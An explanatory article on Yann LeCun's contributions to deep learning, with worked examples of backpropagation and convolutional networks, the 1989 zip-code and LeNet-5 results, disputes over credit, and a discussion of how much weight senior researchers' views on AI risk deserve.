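# Yann LeCun's contributions to deep learning, and how much weight to give senior researchers' views on AI

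## Who is Yann LeCun, and why does his opinion on AI carry weight?

Yann LeCun (born 1960) is a French-American computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the approach to artificial intelligence in which a program with many layers of simple units learns from examples. In the late 1980s he led the work that made convolutional neural networks practical. These networks scan an image with small learned filters, and they became the standard tool for image recognition. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Journalists call the three the "godfathers of AI".

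LeCun is also one of the field's best-known dissenters. He doubts that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will lead to human-like intelligence, and he dismisses the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, which Hinton and Bengio take very seriously. Few people can check the technical questions themselves, so many look to eminent researchers, who disagree here. That makes LeCun a good test case for when a scientist's standing is a reason to believe their predictions about AI.

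### Career

LeCun began working on neural networks as a student in Paris. He earned an engineering diploma in 1983 and a doctorate in computer science from the Université Pierre et Marie Curie in 1987. According to his own *Biographical Sketch*, his thesis introduced an early version of backpropagation, the method now used to train most neural networks.

That work led him to Hinton. In Facebook's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), LeCun recalls describing his algorithm to Terry Sejnowski, one of Hinton's collaborators, at a French workshop in 1985. Sejnowski then told Hinton that a "kid in France" was working on the same things they were. A few months later Hinton came to a conference where LeCun was speaking, read his paper and sought him out. LeCun joined Hinton's group at the University of Toronto in 1987. While there he gave a talk in Montreal,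 where Bengio, then a master's student, kept asking unusually good questions. LeCun later hired him.

In 1988 LeCun moved to Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The character-recognition technology he developed there went into machines that read bank checks, and by his account it read 10 to 20% of all checks in the United States in the early 2000s. He became head of image processing research at AT&T Labs in 1996 and later worked briefly at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton. In 2003 he became a professor at New York University, where he still holds a chair.

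Facebook, later renamed Meta, hired LeCun in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory. Dartmouth's profile *Yann LeCun* lists him as the laboratory's founding director until 2017 and as Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025. He then left to start a company, AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum after a simple transformation. The most popular transformation, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a review article for *Nature*, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They compare the weights to knobs, and adjusting them changes what the network computes. A network that can tell a cat from a dog stores what it has learned about them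 in its weights, rather than following a rule that someone wrote down.

Training is the process of finding good weights. A computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in whichever direction shrinks the error. The hard part is finding that direction and how far to move each weight. One could change a single weight, run the whole network again and see whether the error fell, but repeating this for hundreds of millions of weights would take far too long. Backpropagation calculates the adjustments for all the weights in one pass, working backwards from the output.

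A toy network with two weights shows how. It has one input, one unit in the middle and one output.

- The input is 2 and the first weight is 1, so the middle unit passes on 2 × 1 = 2.
- The second weight is 0.5, so the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1.
- The right answer is 2, so the output is too low by 1.

Both weights should go up, the second more than the first. The second weight multiplies a 2, so a small increase in it raises the output by twice as much. A small increase in the first weight is doubled at the middle unit and then halved by the second weight, so the output rises by the size of the increase. The learning rule multiplies each weight's effect on the output (2 for the second weight, 1 for the first) by the size of the miss and by a small step size chosen in advance, here 0.1, and changes the weight by the result. The second weight goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and the first from 1 to 1.1. On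 the next run the output is 2 × 1.1 × 0.7 = 1.54, and the miss has shrunk from 1 to 0.46.

In symbols, call the input x, the weights w₁ and w₂, the output y = w₂w₁x and the target t, and measure the error as E = ½(y − t)². Calculus then gives the effect of each weight on the error:

- ∂E/∂w₂ = (y − t) · w₁x = −1 × 2 = −2
- ∂E/∂w₁ = (y − t) · w₂ · x = −1 × 0.5 × 2 = −1

The minus signs mean that raising the weight lowers the error. The "back" in backpropagation refers to the step that introduces the factor w₂ in the last line. To find how much an early weight contributed to the error, the method multiplies the output error back through the later weights. A network with fifty layers has more factors, but the principle is still the chain rule for derivatives.

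In practice, a computer repeats this on small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. Researchers then try the network on a test set, made up of examples not used in training, because a network that had only memorised its training data would be useless.

A language model is a neural network that learns in this way from text. It is trained to predict the next piece of a passage, usually a word or part of one. Given "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the word that came next in the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because no human has to label anything when the right answers are already in the text. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun explains that the approach suits language because the list of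 possible words is finite, so a program can assign a probability to each even though nobody can say exactly which will follow. Developers then train the model further, for instance by having people rate its answers or having a computer check whether the programs and proofs it writes are correct.

LeCun had advocated self-supervised learning for years, and its success with text still surprised him. He had expected the breakthrough to come from video.

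### What the Turing Award honours

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society that gives the award, announced it on 27 March 2019. The society honoured the three for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (ACM, 2019). The announcement also lists each one's contributions.

ACM's list of LeCun's contributions begins with convolutional networks, which he was the first to train on images of handwritten digits. ACM also credits him with an early version of backpropagation and with ways to make it faster. The last contribution it lists is an idea he developed with his colleague Léon Bottou, that people can build a learning system from modules and let software run backpropagation through all of them automatically. Every modern deep learning program works this way. In Facebook's account, LeCun says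 Bottou deserves the credit for this idea.

Hinton's entry includes a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, which showed that networks trained by backpropagation learn useful internal descriptions of their data. Two of the three entries therefore list backpropagation, but neither laureate has sole claim to it, since LeCun and colleagues wrote that several groups discovered it independently during the 1970s and 1980s. Bengio's entry includes a 2000 paper on neural networks that model language, a precursor to the systems behind today's chatbots.

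The award also recognised persistence. By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks. They expected training to get stuck at weights that still gave a large error but that no small change could improve. The NYU Center for Data Science describes LeCun as one of a handful of scientists who kept working on neural networks. Large networks turned out to get badly stuck only rarely. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a deep network in ImageNet, a competition in recognising objects in photographs, and almost halved the error rate. *Deep Learning for AI*, the joint Turing lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes the winning entry as having a few novelties but being basically the kind of network that LeCun's group had been developing for many years. Computer vision researchers quickly switched to neural networks. LeCun told Communications of the ACM,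 in the article *Neural Net Worth*, that they were convinced by "experimental results", "not theorems".

The same article calls the three "academic heretics who turned out to be right", which is probably the best reason to take LeCun's opinions seriously. He made a technical judgement that most of his field rejected, stuck to it for well over a decade, and was correct. But other researchers have been just as stubborn about ideas that failed, and they get little attention and no prizes. Having been right against the majority once is therefore weaker evidence about the next such disagreement than it seems.

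The judgement also concerned only whether a method would work on tasks where anyone could count the mistakes. ACM's list contains no forecasts about society and no work on the dangers of advanced AI for any of the three. Even on language models, LeCun's record is less relevant than one might expect. They are trained with backpropagation, so his early work bears on them directly, but he told Manyika that he "wasn't particularly interested" in language processing himself.

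### One award, opposite conclusions

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview published in *Fortune* on 1 October, reported that LeCun was the only one of the three laureates not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. He was not worried "at all" about it wiping out humanity. A few days earlier, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quoted Hinton's warning that an AI pursuing some other goal might come to want to get rid of people. A November CBS News profile of Bengio was headlined *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

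Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about the dangers of AI, so a Turing Award is not enough to show that a laureate's view of them is probably right. Ranking the three by their honours does not solve the problem. LeCun would rank behind Hinton, who also has a Nobel Prize, and Bengio, whom CBS News describes as the most cited scientist alive, but citations measure how much other researchers use someone's papers, not that person's foresight. The two-to-one split against LeCun is also weak evidence, because three people are a very small sample and their views are not independent. LeCun trained under Hinton, hired Bengio, and worked alongside both for decades.

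Part of the trouble is that the question "should we listen to LeCun?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Readers can settle how good LeCun's scientific work is by looking at papers, experiments and the history of who did what. His opinions about AI in 2030 have no bearing on that question.

The soundness of LeCun's arguments doesn't depend on his prizes. For example, he holds that predicting video differs fundamentally from predicting text, because no one knows how to assign probabilities to every possible next frame. That claim is right or wrong whoever makes it, and a first-year student could refute it with the right experiment.

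Is LeCun's standing, meaning his reputation from past work, awards and positions, itself evidence? If it is, someone who has heard none of his arguments should think a claim more likely to be true after learning that he believes it.

A brilliant scientist can argue badly, especially outside the area of their original work. Treating LeCun's early work as overrated because he seems wrong about language models is as common a mistake as trusting his arguments because of that work. An expert's opinion can be worth something even when the stated argument for it is weak, since people who have spent forty years on a subject often know more than they can put into words.

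The last of the three questions is about deference, which means adopting someone's view, or moving towards it, because that person holds it rather than because of their arguments. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then learns that LeCun thinks it negligible and lowers her estimate to 7% without hearing his reasons. She has deferred to him slightly. If she had instead lowered it because of his arguments, and would have found them equally convincing from an anonymous author, she would not have deferred to him at all.

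In most real cases, people judge part of an argument themselves and take part of it on trust. LeCun's claim about video draws on long experience, as he had been working on video prediction for at least ten years before self-supervised learning took off with text. Someone may be able to judge his logic and still have to take his word for how those ten years of experiments went, which is one of his premises.

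## How does a convolutional network work, and what did LeCun's group show?

Others can check LeCun's early experiments because his group at Bell Labs published its network designs, dataset sizes and error rates. One of the networks is so small that another researcher later rebuilt it and trained it on a laptop in a minute and a half.

The group wanted a computer to read handwritten digits. Most systems of the time did this in two stages. Engineers wrote a program, called a feature extractor, to measure whatever they thought would tell the digits apart, and a learning algorithm then sorted the digits by those measurements. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, called choosing good features "a daunting task" that engineers had to repeat for every new problem. LeCun's group wanted the network to learn the features directly from the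 pixels too.

An ordinary network, in which every unit connects to every pixel, can do this to some extent, but it needs a huge number of weights. It also makes no use of the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together, so it would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way. And it has to learn to detect the same stroke separately in every place it might appear.

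### Filters, feature maps and shared weights

In a convolutional network, each unit in the first layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, for example 5 by 5 pixels. The 25 weights on those pixels form a filter, and the unit's output is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. A group of units uses the same filter, each on a different patch. Their outputs, arranged in the same layout as the patches, form a feature map, which shows where the pattern occurs in the image. A layer usually has several feature maps, each with its own filter.

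In symbols, the unit in row i and column j of a feature map computes

y(i, j) = f( b + Σᵤ Σᵥ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v) )

Here x is the image, w holds the filter's weights, and u and v run over the filter's rows and columns. The bias b is one more learned number, and f is the simple transformation that every unit applies to its sum. Mathematicians call this kind of sum a convolution. Strictly, a convolution flips the filter first, but that makes no difference when the filter is learned. The weights w(u, v) do not depend on i or j, so every position uses the same ones, which is called weight sharing.

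Take an image of three rows and five columns, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank paper, that contains one vertical stroke. The filter is 2 by 2, with −1 in both cells of its left column and 1 in both cells of its right column, so it responds to the left edge of a stroke. If the stroke is in column 2 and the filter sits in the top left corner, the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2. One step to the right, the stroke is under the −1s and the sum is −2. The bias is zero, and f turns negative numbers into zero. Every row of the image is the same, so one row of each stage is enough to follow what happens:

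| Stroke in | Image | Filter sums | Feature map | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 2 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 2 −2 0 0 | 2 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| Column 3 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 2 −2 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 1 0 |
| Column 4 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 2 −2 | 0 0 2 0 | 0 1 |

When the stroke moves one column to the right, the feature map also moves one column to the right and otherwise stays the same, because the filter does the same arithmetic at every position. This can fail only at the border, where part of the pattern may be cut off.

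The last column of the table shows subsampling, which replaces each 2 by 2 block of the feature map with its average. This halves the map's height and width and removes some information about exact position. Strokes in columns 2 and 3 now give the same result, although a stroke in column 4 still gives a different one. LeCun and his co-authors thought this loss was useful. To recognise a 7, it is enough to know that a roughly horizontal line begins at the upper left, that there is a corner at the upper right, and that a roughly vertical line ends lower down. The exact positions vary from one writer to the next, so relying on them could cause errors.

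The next layer applies new filters to the shrunken maps. Each new filter covers more of the original image, so it can combine edges into corners and other larger shapes.

Weight sharing also helps a network generalise, meaning that it does well on images it was not trained on. LeCun and his co-authors give an approximate rule for how much worse a learning system does on new examples than on its training examples:

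E_test − E_train ≈ k (h / P)^α

P is the number of training examples, h measures how complicated a pattern the system can fit, k is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. More data or a smaller h shrinks the gap. Sharing weights lowers h because training then has fewer numbers to adjust. But a network with too few weights can't fit even its training examples, so the aim is to remove only the adjustable numbers that the task doesn't require.

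Sharing weights also lets the network learn more from each image. During training, backpropagation calculates an adjustment for each connection as if it had its own weight, then adds up the adjustments for all the connections that share a weight. A single image of a 4 therefore trains a filter at hundreds of positions, and what the filter learns in one corner also applies in the others.

### The two networks of 1989

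At the 1989 meeting of NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, LeCun, Boser and colleagues presented *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, which applied these ideas to real mail. The digits came from zip codes on letters that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Postal Service contractors had already located the zip codes and separated them into single digits. The group scaled each digit to 16 by 16 pixels and placed it in a 28 by 28 plane so that the filters would not run off the edge.

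The network has four hidden layers, H1 to H4, and an output layer. A free parameter is a weight or bias that training can set independently of the others.

| Layer | What it does | Output | Connections | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 5 × 5 filters | 4 maps of 24 × 24 | 59,904 | 104 |
| H2 | Averages 2 × 2 blocks | 4 maps of 12 × 12 | 2,880 | 8 |
| H3 | 5 × 5 filters | 12 maps of 8 × 8 | 32,768 | 512 |
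| H4 | Averages 2 × 2 blocks | 12 maps of 4 × 4 | 960 | 24 |
| Output | Scores each digit | 10 units | 1,930 | 1,930 |
| Total | | | 98,442 | 2,578 |

A 5 by 5 filter fits into a 28 by 28 plane in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so each map in H1 has 576 units. The units in a map share 25 weights and a bias, so each map has 26 parameters and the four maps have 104. If every unit had its own weights and bias, the layer would have 59,904 parameters. Connecting every unit to the whole plane as well would raise that to about 1.8 million.

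Each averaging layer has one weight and one bias per map. In H3, each filter takes input from one or two of the four maps in the layer below. The 20 links between maps have 25 weights each, which makes 512 parameters with the 12 biases. The output layer doesn't share weights among its units. Each of its ten units has a bias and connects to all 192 units in H4, so this layer has three quarters of the network's free parameters.

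The group trained the network on 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones. Training took 30 passes through these digits and about three days on a Sun workstation. The test set contained 2,007 other handwritten digits and 700 printed ones in fonts that the training set lacked. The network got 3.4% of the test set wrong. All of its mistakes were on handwritten digits, so its error rate on those was about 4.6%.

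A mail-sorting machine can pass doubtful cases to a person, so the group also measured what share of digits the network would have to reject to lower its error rate to 1%. For handwritten digits, the share was 9%. That figure is probably a little optimistic, because the group acknowledged setting the rejection thresholds using the test digits. However, about half of the network's mistakes came from digits that the earlier software had cut out badly, and another quarter came from wrong labels in the data.

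The main advance was that the engineers designed little of the network by hand. Backpropagation set every weight, whereas people had chosen the weights of the first few layers in the group's system from the previous year. The network's alternating filters and averaging resembled the Neocognitron, an earlier network by Kunihiko Fukushima that did not use backpropagation.

This network is easily confused with a larger one that the same seven people described in a journal that year. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) presented the larger network, which had 9,760 parameters and a test error of 5.0%. That figure covers only handwritten digits, so it should be compared with the smaller network's 4.6%, not its 3.4%. The smaller network did slightly better with about a quarter of the parameters.

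The group got from the larger design to the smaller one with the help of a method for finding weights that a network can do without. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, a paper from the same conference, estimated how much the training error would rise if they set a given weight to zero. The obvious approach is to delete the smallest weights, but a small weight can matter a lot if the error is very sensitive to it. They scored each weight u by

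s = ½ h u²

where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight, a measure of how sharply the error curves upwards as the weight changes. A weight of 1 with h = 0.02 scores 0.01. A weight of 0.2 with h = 5 scores 0.1, so deleting it would do ten times as much damage even though it is five times smaller.

The formula comes from approximating the error near its minimum. The slope there is zero, so the effect of a small change in the weights depends mainly on the curvature. The three researchers ignored interactions between weights, because including them would have required a table of 6.5 million numbers for their network. They then deleted the lowest-scoring weights, retrained the network and repeated the process. They could remove about 60% of the parameters in the 2,578-parameter network with almost no loss of performance.

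Ignoring interactions between weights is a problem because two weights may each be dispensable only while the other remains. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, took these interactions into account and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. Their method could delete more weights for the same error.

### What thirty-three years of progress added

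In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the larger of the two 1989 networks, which had 9,760 parameters. The original took three days to train, while his version took about 90 seconds on a MacBook Air without using its graphics processor. His version got 4.09% of the test digits wrong, compared with 5.0% in 1989.

The two figures are not quite comparable. Karpathy believed the original digits were lost, so he used digits from MNIST, a later collection, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. He also had to guess some details the original paper left out, such as which maps fed into which. Still, his result was close enough to show that the network works roughly as LeCun's group described.

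He then improved the network with methods invented since. The first, a modern way of measuring the error, let the network fit its training digits perfectly but raised the test error slightly, to 4.38%. A newer rule for adjusting the weights lowered it to 3.59%. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, to give the network more variations to train on, lowered it to 2.19%. Finally, he added dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them, and replaced the units' S-shaped transformation with a simpler one that turns negative sums into zero. Together, these two changes lowered the error to 1.59%, or 32 mistakes in 2,007 digits.

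Training on about seven times as many digits also helped, cutting the error rate to 2.74% for the nearly unmodified 1989 network and 1.25% for the modernised one. But Karpathy was running out of easy improvements, and he concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

The same changes might have achieved less on the original mail, because if the zip codes contained as many badly cut and mislabelled digits as the group found in its other test, no training method could have removed all of those errors. Whatever the exact numbers, the basic recipe of 1989 was sound. It mostly lacked data, computing power and better ways to stop a network from memorising its examples. Karpathy also tried a miniature transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and could not get it to match the convolutional network at that size.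 A convolutional network is built on the assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image, which helps when examples are scarce.

### LeNet-5 and its rivals

By 1998 LeCun's group had more data and faster machines. In a paper that year, LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner described LeNet-5, a larger network of the same kind. It takes a 32 by 32 image, applies six filters, averages, applies sixteen more filters and averages again. Another 120 filters, each as large as the maps below it, then combine the results into 120 numbers, which feed into a layer of 84 units. The network has 345,308 connections and 60,000 trainable parameters, more than 20 times as many as the small network of 1989.

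The designers drew a stylised picture of each digit on a grid of 7 by 12 cells, so the last layer has 84 units, one for each cell. The network outputs the digit whose picture is closest to the pattern in those units. Characters that look alike, such as the letter O and zero, have similar patterns, so a later stage that takes into account which text is likely can more easily correct a confusion between them.

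The group also built MNIST, the collection that Karpathy later used. The US standards institute NIST had collected digits from Census Bureau employees for training and from high-school students for testing, and the employees' digits were much cleaner. A system trained on one group and tested on the other would have been judged partly on that difference, so LeCun and his colleagues mixed the two. They used 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing.

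They then compared many methods on the same digits:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier (one weighted sum per digit) | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the most similar training digits) | 5.0% |
| Fully connected network with two hidden layers | 2.95% |
| LeNet-1, with about 2,600 parameters | 1.7% |
| Support vector machine, standard version | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
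| LeNet-5, trained with extra distorted images | 0.8% |
| Support vector machine, best variant | 0.8% |
| Three copies of the similar LeNet-4 combined, with distorted images | 0.7% |

Convolutional networks clearly beat fully connected ones. LeNet-1, an early convolutional network about the size of the small one from 1989, made far fewer mistakes than a fully connected network with many times more parameters.

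The lead over support vector machines was much less clear. This method, then new, separates categories by drawing the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. LeCun's group wrote in their 1998 abstract that convolutional networks "outperform all other techniques", but the uncertainty in the error rates was about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the gap between the best entry and the best support vector machine. Support vector machines also had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done just as well if the pixels had been scrambled in the same way in every image, which LeCun's group found remarkable. This may help explain why the results did not win over the rest of the field.

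LeNet-5 had a practical advantage over the standard support vector machine, which needed about 14 million multiplications to read one digit, dozens of times as many as LeNet-5. A streamlined support vector machine needed only about 60% more than LeNet-5, with an error rate of 1.1%. LeCun's group expected the advantage of neural networks to grow as datasets did. Most researchers were moving away from neural networks at the time, but the image-recognition contests of 2011 and 2012 bore out the prediction.

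By the reasoning behind weight sharing, a fully connected network with hundreds of thousands of weights should do badly on new digits. The one LeCun's group trained did worse than LeNet-5 but much better than they expected, which they called "somewhat of a mystery". They guessed that training keeps such networks simple at first, because the weights start small and grow gradually. The number of parameters is therefore only a rough guide to how well a network will generalise.

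MNIST digits are centred, so the test hardly measured how well the networks read shifted or misshapen characters. LeCun's group estimated that LeNet-5 could still read a character moved up or down by about half its height, turned by up to 30 degrees or changed in size by up to a factor of two. It fails beyond those limits, and LeCun's online demonstration *Shift Invariance* shows that the network no longer recognises a 4 once it has moved too far down.

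### Reading checks

Banks wanted machines that could read the amount on a check, and recognising single digits is only part of that job. The machine first has to find the amount, which can look like a date or a check number, and then split it into characters. These steps depend on one another because it is hard to tell where a handwritten digit ends without knowing which digit it is.

Engineers usually built a separate program for each step and adjusted the programs by hand until they worked together. The second half of the 1998 paper describes an alternative called a graph transformer network. Each step passes on a graph of possible answers, with a penalty for each, rather than a single answer. The last step picks the path through the graph with the lowest total penalty.

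Suppose someone writes "47" with a gap in the 4, and the program cuts it into three pieces of ink. One reading joins the first two pieces into a 4 and takes the third as a 7. LeNet-5 gives these penalties of 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 0.5. The other reading treats each piece as a separate character. The two halves of the 4 don't clearly resemble any character and get penalties of 1.5 and 2.0, so the total with the 7 is 3.8. The program chooses 47 because it has the lower total, and so decides which pieces belong together at the same time as it identifies the characters.

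The penalties vary smoothly with the weights, so backpropagation can carry an error in the final amount back through the whole chain. Training lowers the penalty of the correct amount relative to all the alternatives. Each training example needs only a picture of a check and the correct amount, so nobody has to mark where each digit begins and ends.

Joint training of this kind worked well on words written with an electronic pen. The group first trained a network on single characters and then trained the whole system on words, which cut word errors from 4.6% to 3.2% with a dictionary of about 25,000 words. Joint training mattered much less on checks. The new reader read 82% of 646 machine-printed business checks correctly, compared with 68% for its predecessor. Both made errors on 1% and rejected the rest. LeCun and his co-authors credited the improvement to a larger network, more training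 data, better use of the rules for writing amounts and easier tuning, and described the role of joint training as minor. Bottou and Le Cun explain in *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition* (2005) that they had only a few thousand check images, so they trained only LeNet-5's last layer and a few scaling factors jointly. The check reader is therefore much better evidence for convolutional networks than for training a whole system at once.

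Handwritten checks were harder. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, reported that on a realistic mixture of business and personal checks, the system read 50% correctly, got 1% wrong and left 49% for people to read. That was enough for banks to save money. NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built the system into its check-reading machines, and banks began using it in June 1996.

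How many checks it read is less certain. The share of 10 to 20% is LeCun's own estimate, as is an earlier figure of 10%. The group's papers give numbers of checks instead, and these conflict. The 1998 paper's abstract gives several million a day, but its introduction gives millions a month, as do the papers on check reading from before and after it.

Americans wrote roughly fifty billion checks a year in the 1990s, so a 10% share would be about 14 million a day. Five million a day would be less than 4%, and five million a month only about 0.1%. LeCun's estimate could still be right for the early 2000s, because more banks may have installed the machines by then. The 2005 paper still gives millions a month, but its wording is almost the same as in the earlier papers, so the figure may have been carried over without an update.

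## Who deserves the credit for convolutional networks?

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, published the basic design of the convolutional network ten years before the zip-code papers from LeCun's group, and other researchers had trained such networks with backpropagation by 1988. LeCun's group showed that a convolutional network could read real handwriting well enough for a business to use it. Whether that makes LeCun the inventor depends on what counts as inventing. The answer affects how much weight to give his views on AI, because much of his standing comes from this one line of work.

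### From the Neocognitron to AlexNet

| Year | Who | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | Fukushima (Neocognitron) | Layers of shared filters alternating with layers that blur exact position |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Backpropagation with shared filters, on a toy image problem |
| 1987 | Waibel (time-delay network) | The same combination applied to speech |
| 1988 | Zhang and colleagues | The same combination applied to images of characters |
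| 1989 | LeCun's group | Training on digits from real mail, with published error rates |
| 2011 | Cireșan and colleagues (DanNet) | Fast training on graphics processors, which won image contests |
| 2012 | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (AlexNet) | Victory in ImageNet, after which most of the field switched |

Fukushima took his design from biology. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found two main types of cell in the part of a cat's brain that first processes vision. Simple cells respond to a bar of light at a particular place and angle, and complex cells are less sensitive to the exact place. Fukushima built a layer modeled on each type and, as *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) explains, repeated the pair. According to the Franklin Institute's *Kunihiko Fukushima*, his previous network, the Cognitron, was poor at recognizing patterns that had moved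 or turned, so he designed the Neocognitron to handle them.

The Neocognitron therefore had filters, weight sharing and subsampling, but it did not learn by backpropagation. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes its learning rules as local and unsupervised. The unit that responded most strongly to a pattern adjusted its weights to respond to it even more strongly. A network trained this way learns patterns that are common in its input, whether or not they help to tell a 3 from an 8, while backpropagation favours patterns that help.

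David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams combined shared filters with backpropagation on a small scale in 1986. Their book chapter on backpropagation included a network that had to tell a T from a C wherever the letter appeared. They gave all the hidden units the same small filter and added up the weight changes from every position, as LeCun's group later did. The network was a demonstration with one layer of filters, and they did not develop it into a reading system.

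Alex Waibel's time-delay network of 1987 applied the same combination to speech. A consonant can come slightly earlier or later in a recording, so the network slides its filters along one dimension, time, rather than two. In 1988, Wei Zhang and colleagues used backpropagation in a convolutional network for images. They published in Japanese with an English abstract, and few people outside Japan noticed the work.

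In 1989, LeCun's group mainly added a hard test on real data and a network that passed it. Most of the later progress was in speed. A Microsoft team that included Patrice Simard, who had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, ran convolutional networks on graphics processors in 2006. In 2011, Dan Cireșan, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, trained much deeper and faster networks, later named DanNet.

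Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, lists four contests in a row that DanNet won between May 2011 and September 2012, on Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, images of brain tissue and cancer detection. On traffic signs it made about half as many mistakes as people, and a third as many as the nearest rival network, which came from LeCun's laboratory at New York University. AlexNet, a similar network that Hinton entered with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet contest at the end of that September.

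### Backpropagation had several discoverers too

Engineers working on control problems, such as steering a rocket, developed precursors of backpropagation in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos proposed using it to train neural networks in a 1982 paper that extended his 1974 thesis.

LeCun published his version of backpropagation in French in 1985. It passed target values for the hidden units back through the network, rather than the derivatives that the modern method uses. Schmidhuber accepts that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams then showed by experiment what the method could do for neural networks, but objects to calling their work an invention. He also points out that computing became about a thousand times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, which helps explain why several people arrived at the method within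 a few years of each other.

In a 1961 paper, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. He called such discoveries multiples, and he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 of them. When the necessary ideas and tools are available, many people can take the next step, and discoveries credited to one person often turn out to have been made by others whose work went unnoticed. Convolutional networks fit this pattern well, since at least three groups combined shared filters with backpropagation between 1986 and 1988.

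Merton still thought that individuals matter. He thought that great scientists are those who take part in many multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person), so replacing one of them would take many other people. LeCun took part in at least two multiples before he turned thirty.

### Did LeCun hide his predecessors?

Schmidhuber has pursued the question of credit for more than a decade. He is best known for developing the LSTM, a network for sequences such as speech, with Sepp Hochreiter. In his 2022 history he complains that several people who republished backpropagation in the 1980s did not cite the earlier work, "not even in later surveys". He also says that plagiarism, intentional or not, still taints the field. He admits to an apparent conflict of interest, since his history features his own group prominently.

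His earlier *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* attacked the 2015 *Nature* review of deep learning by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. Among other things, he objected that they discussed pooling, the step that shrinks a feature map, without naming Juyang Weng, who replaced Fukushima's averaging with taking the largest value. He also objected that they praised fast training on graphics processors without citing Oh and Jung, who had pioneered it in 2004.

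Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LeCun, made a harsher charge in November 2025, after *The Wall Street Journal* published a flattering profile of LeCun. In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus accused him of "plagiarism of ideas", which the US Office of Research Integrity defines as appropriating someone else's idea without giving credit. Marcus wrote that LeCun neither invented convolutional networks nor was the first to train them with backpropagation, and that LeCun rarely mentions those who did. In a follow-up, *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he added Waibel and Les Atlas, who brought the word "convolutional" into neural networks, to the people he says LeCun slighted.

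Marcus is right about the order of events, but the charge of concealment is harder to support, at least for Fukushima's Neocognitron. In their 1989 conference paper, Le Cun and colleagues wrote that their alternating layers were "reminiscent of the Neocognitron architecture" and named backpropagation as the notable difference. They also cited Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams for weight sharing. The laureates' 2015 review likewise traces convolutional networks to the Neocognitron and mentions time-delay networks.

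However, the 1989 reference list includes neither Waibel nor Zhang. Leaving out Waibel is harder to excuse, because LeCun probably knew about the time-delay network. He had been working in Hinton's group in Toronto, and Hinton co-wrote the main paper on it. LeCun's long 1998 paper does cover time-delay networks, describing them as convolutional networks that share weights along time. Marcus offers no evidence that LeCun had seen Zhang's work, a conference paper in Japanese. Rediscovering an idea is not plagiarism, so Marcus has shown that LeCun came to convolutional networks later, but not that he plagiarised them.

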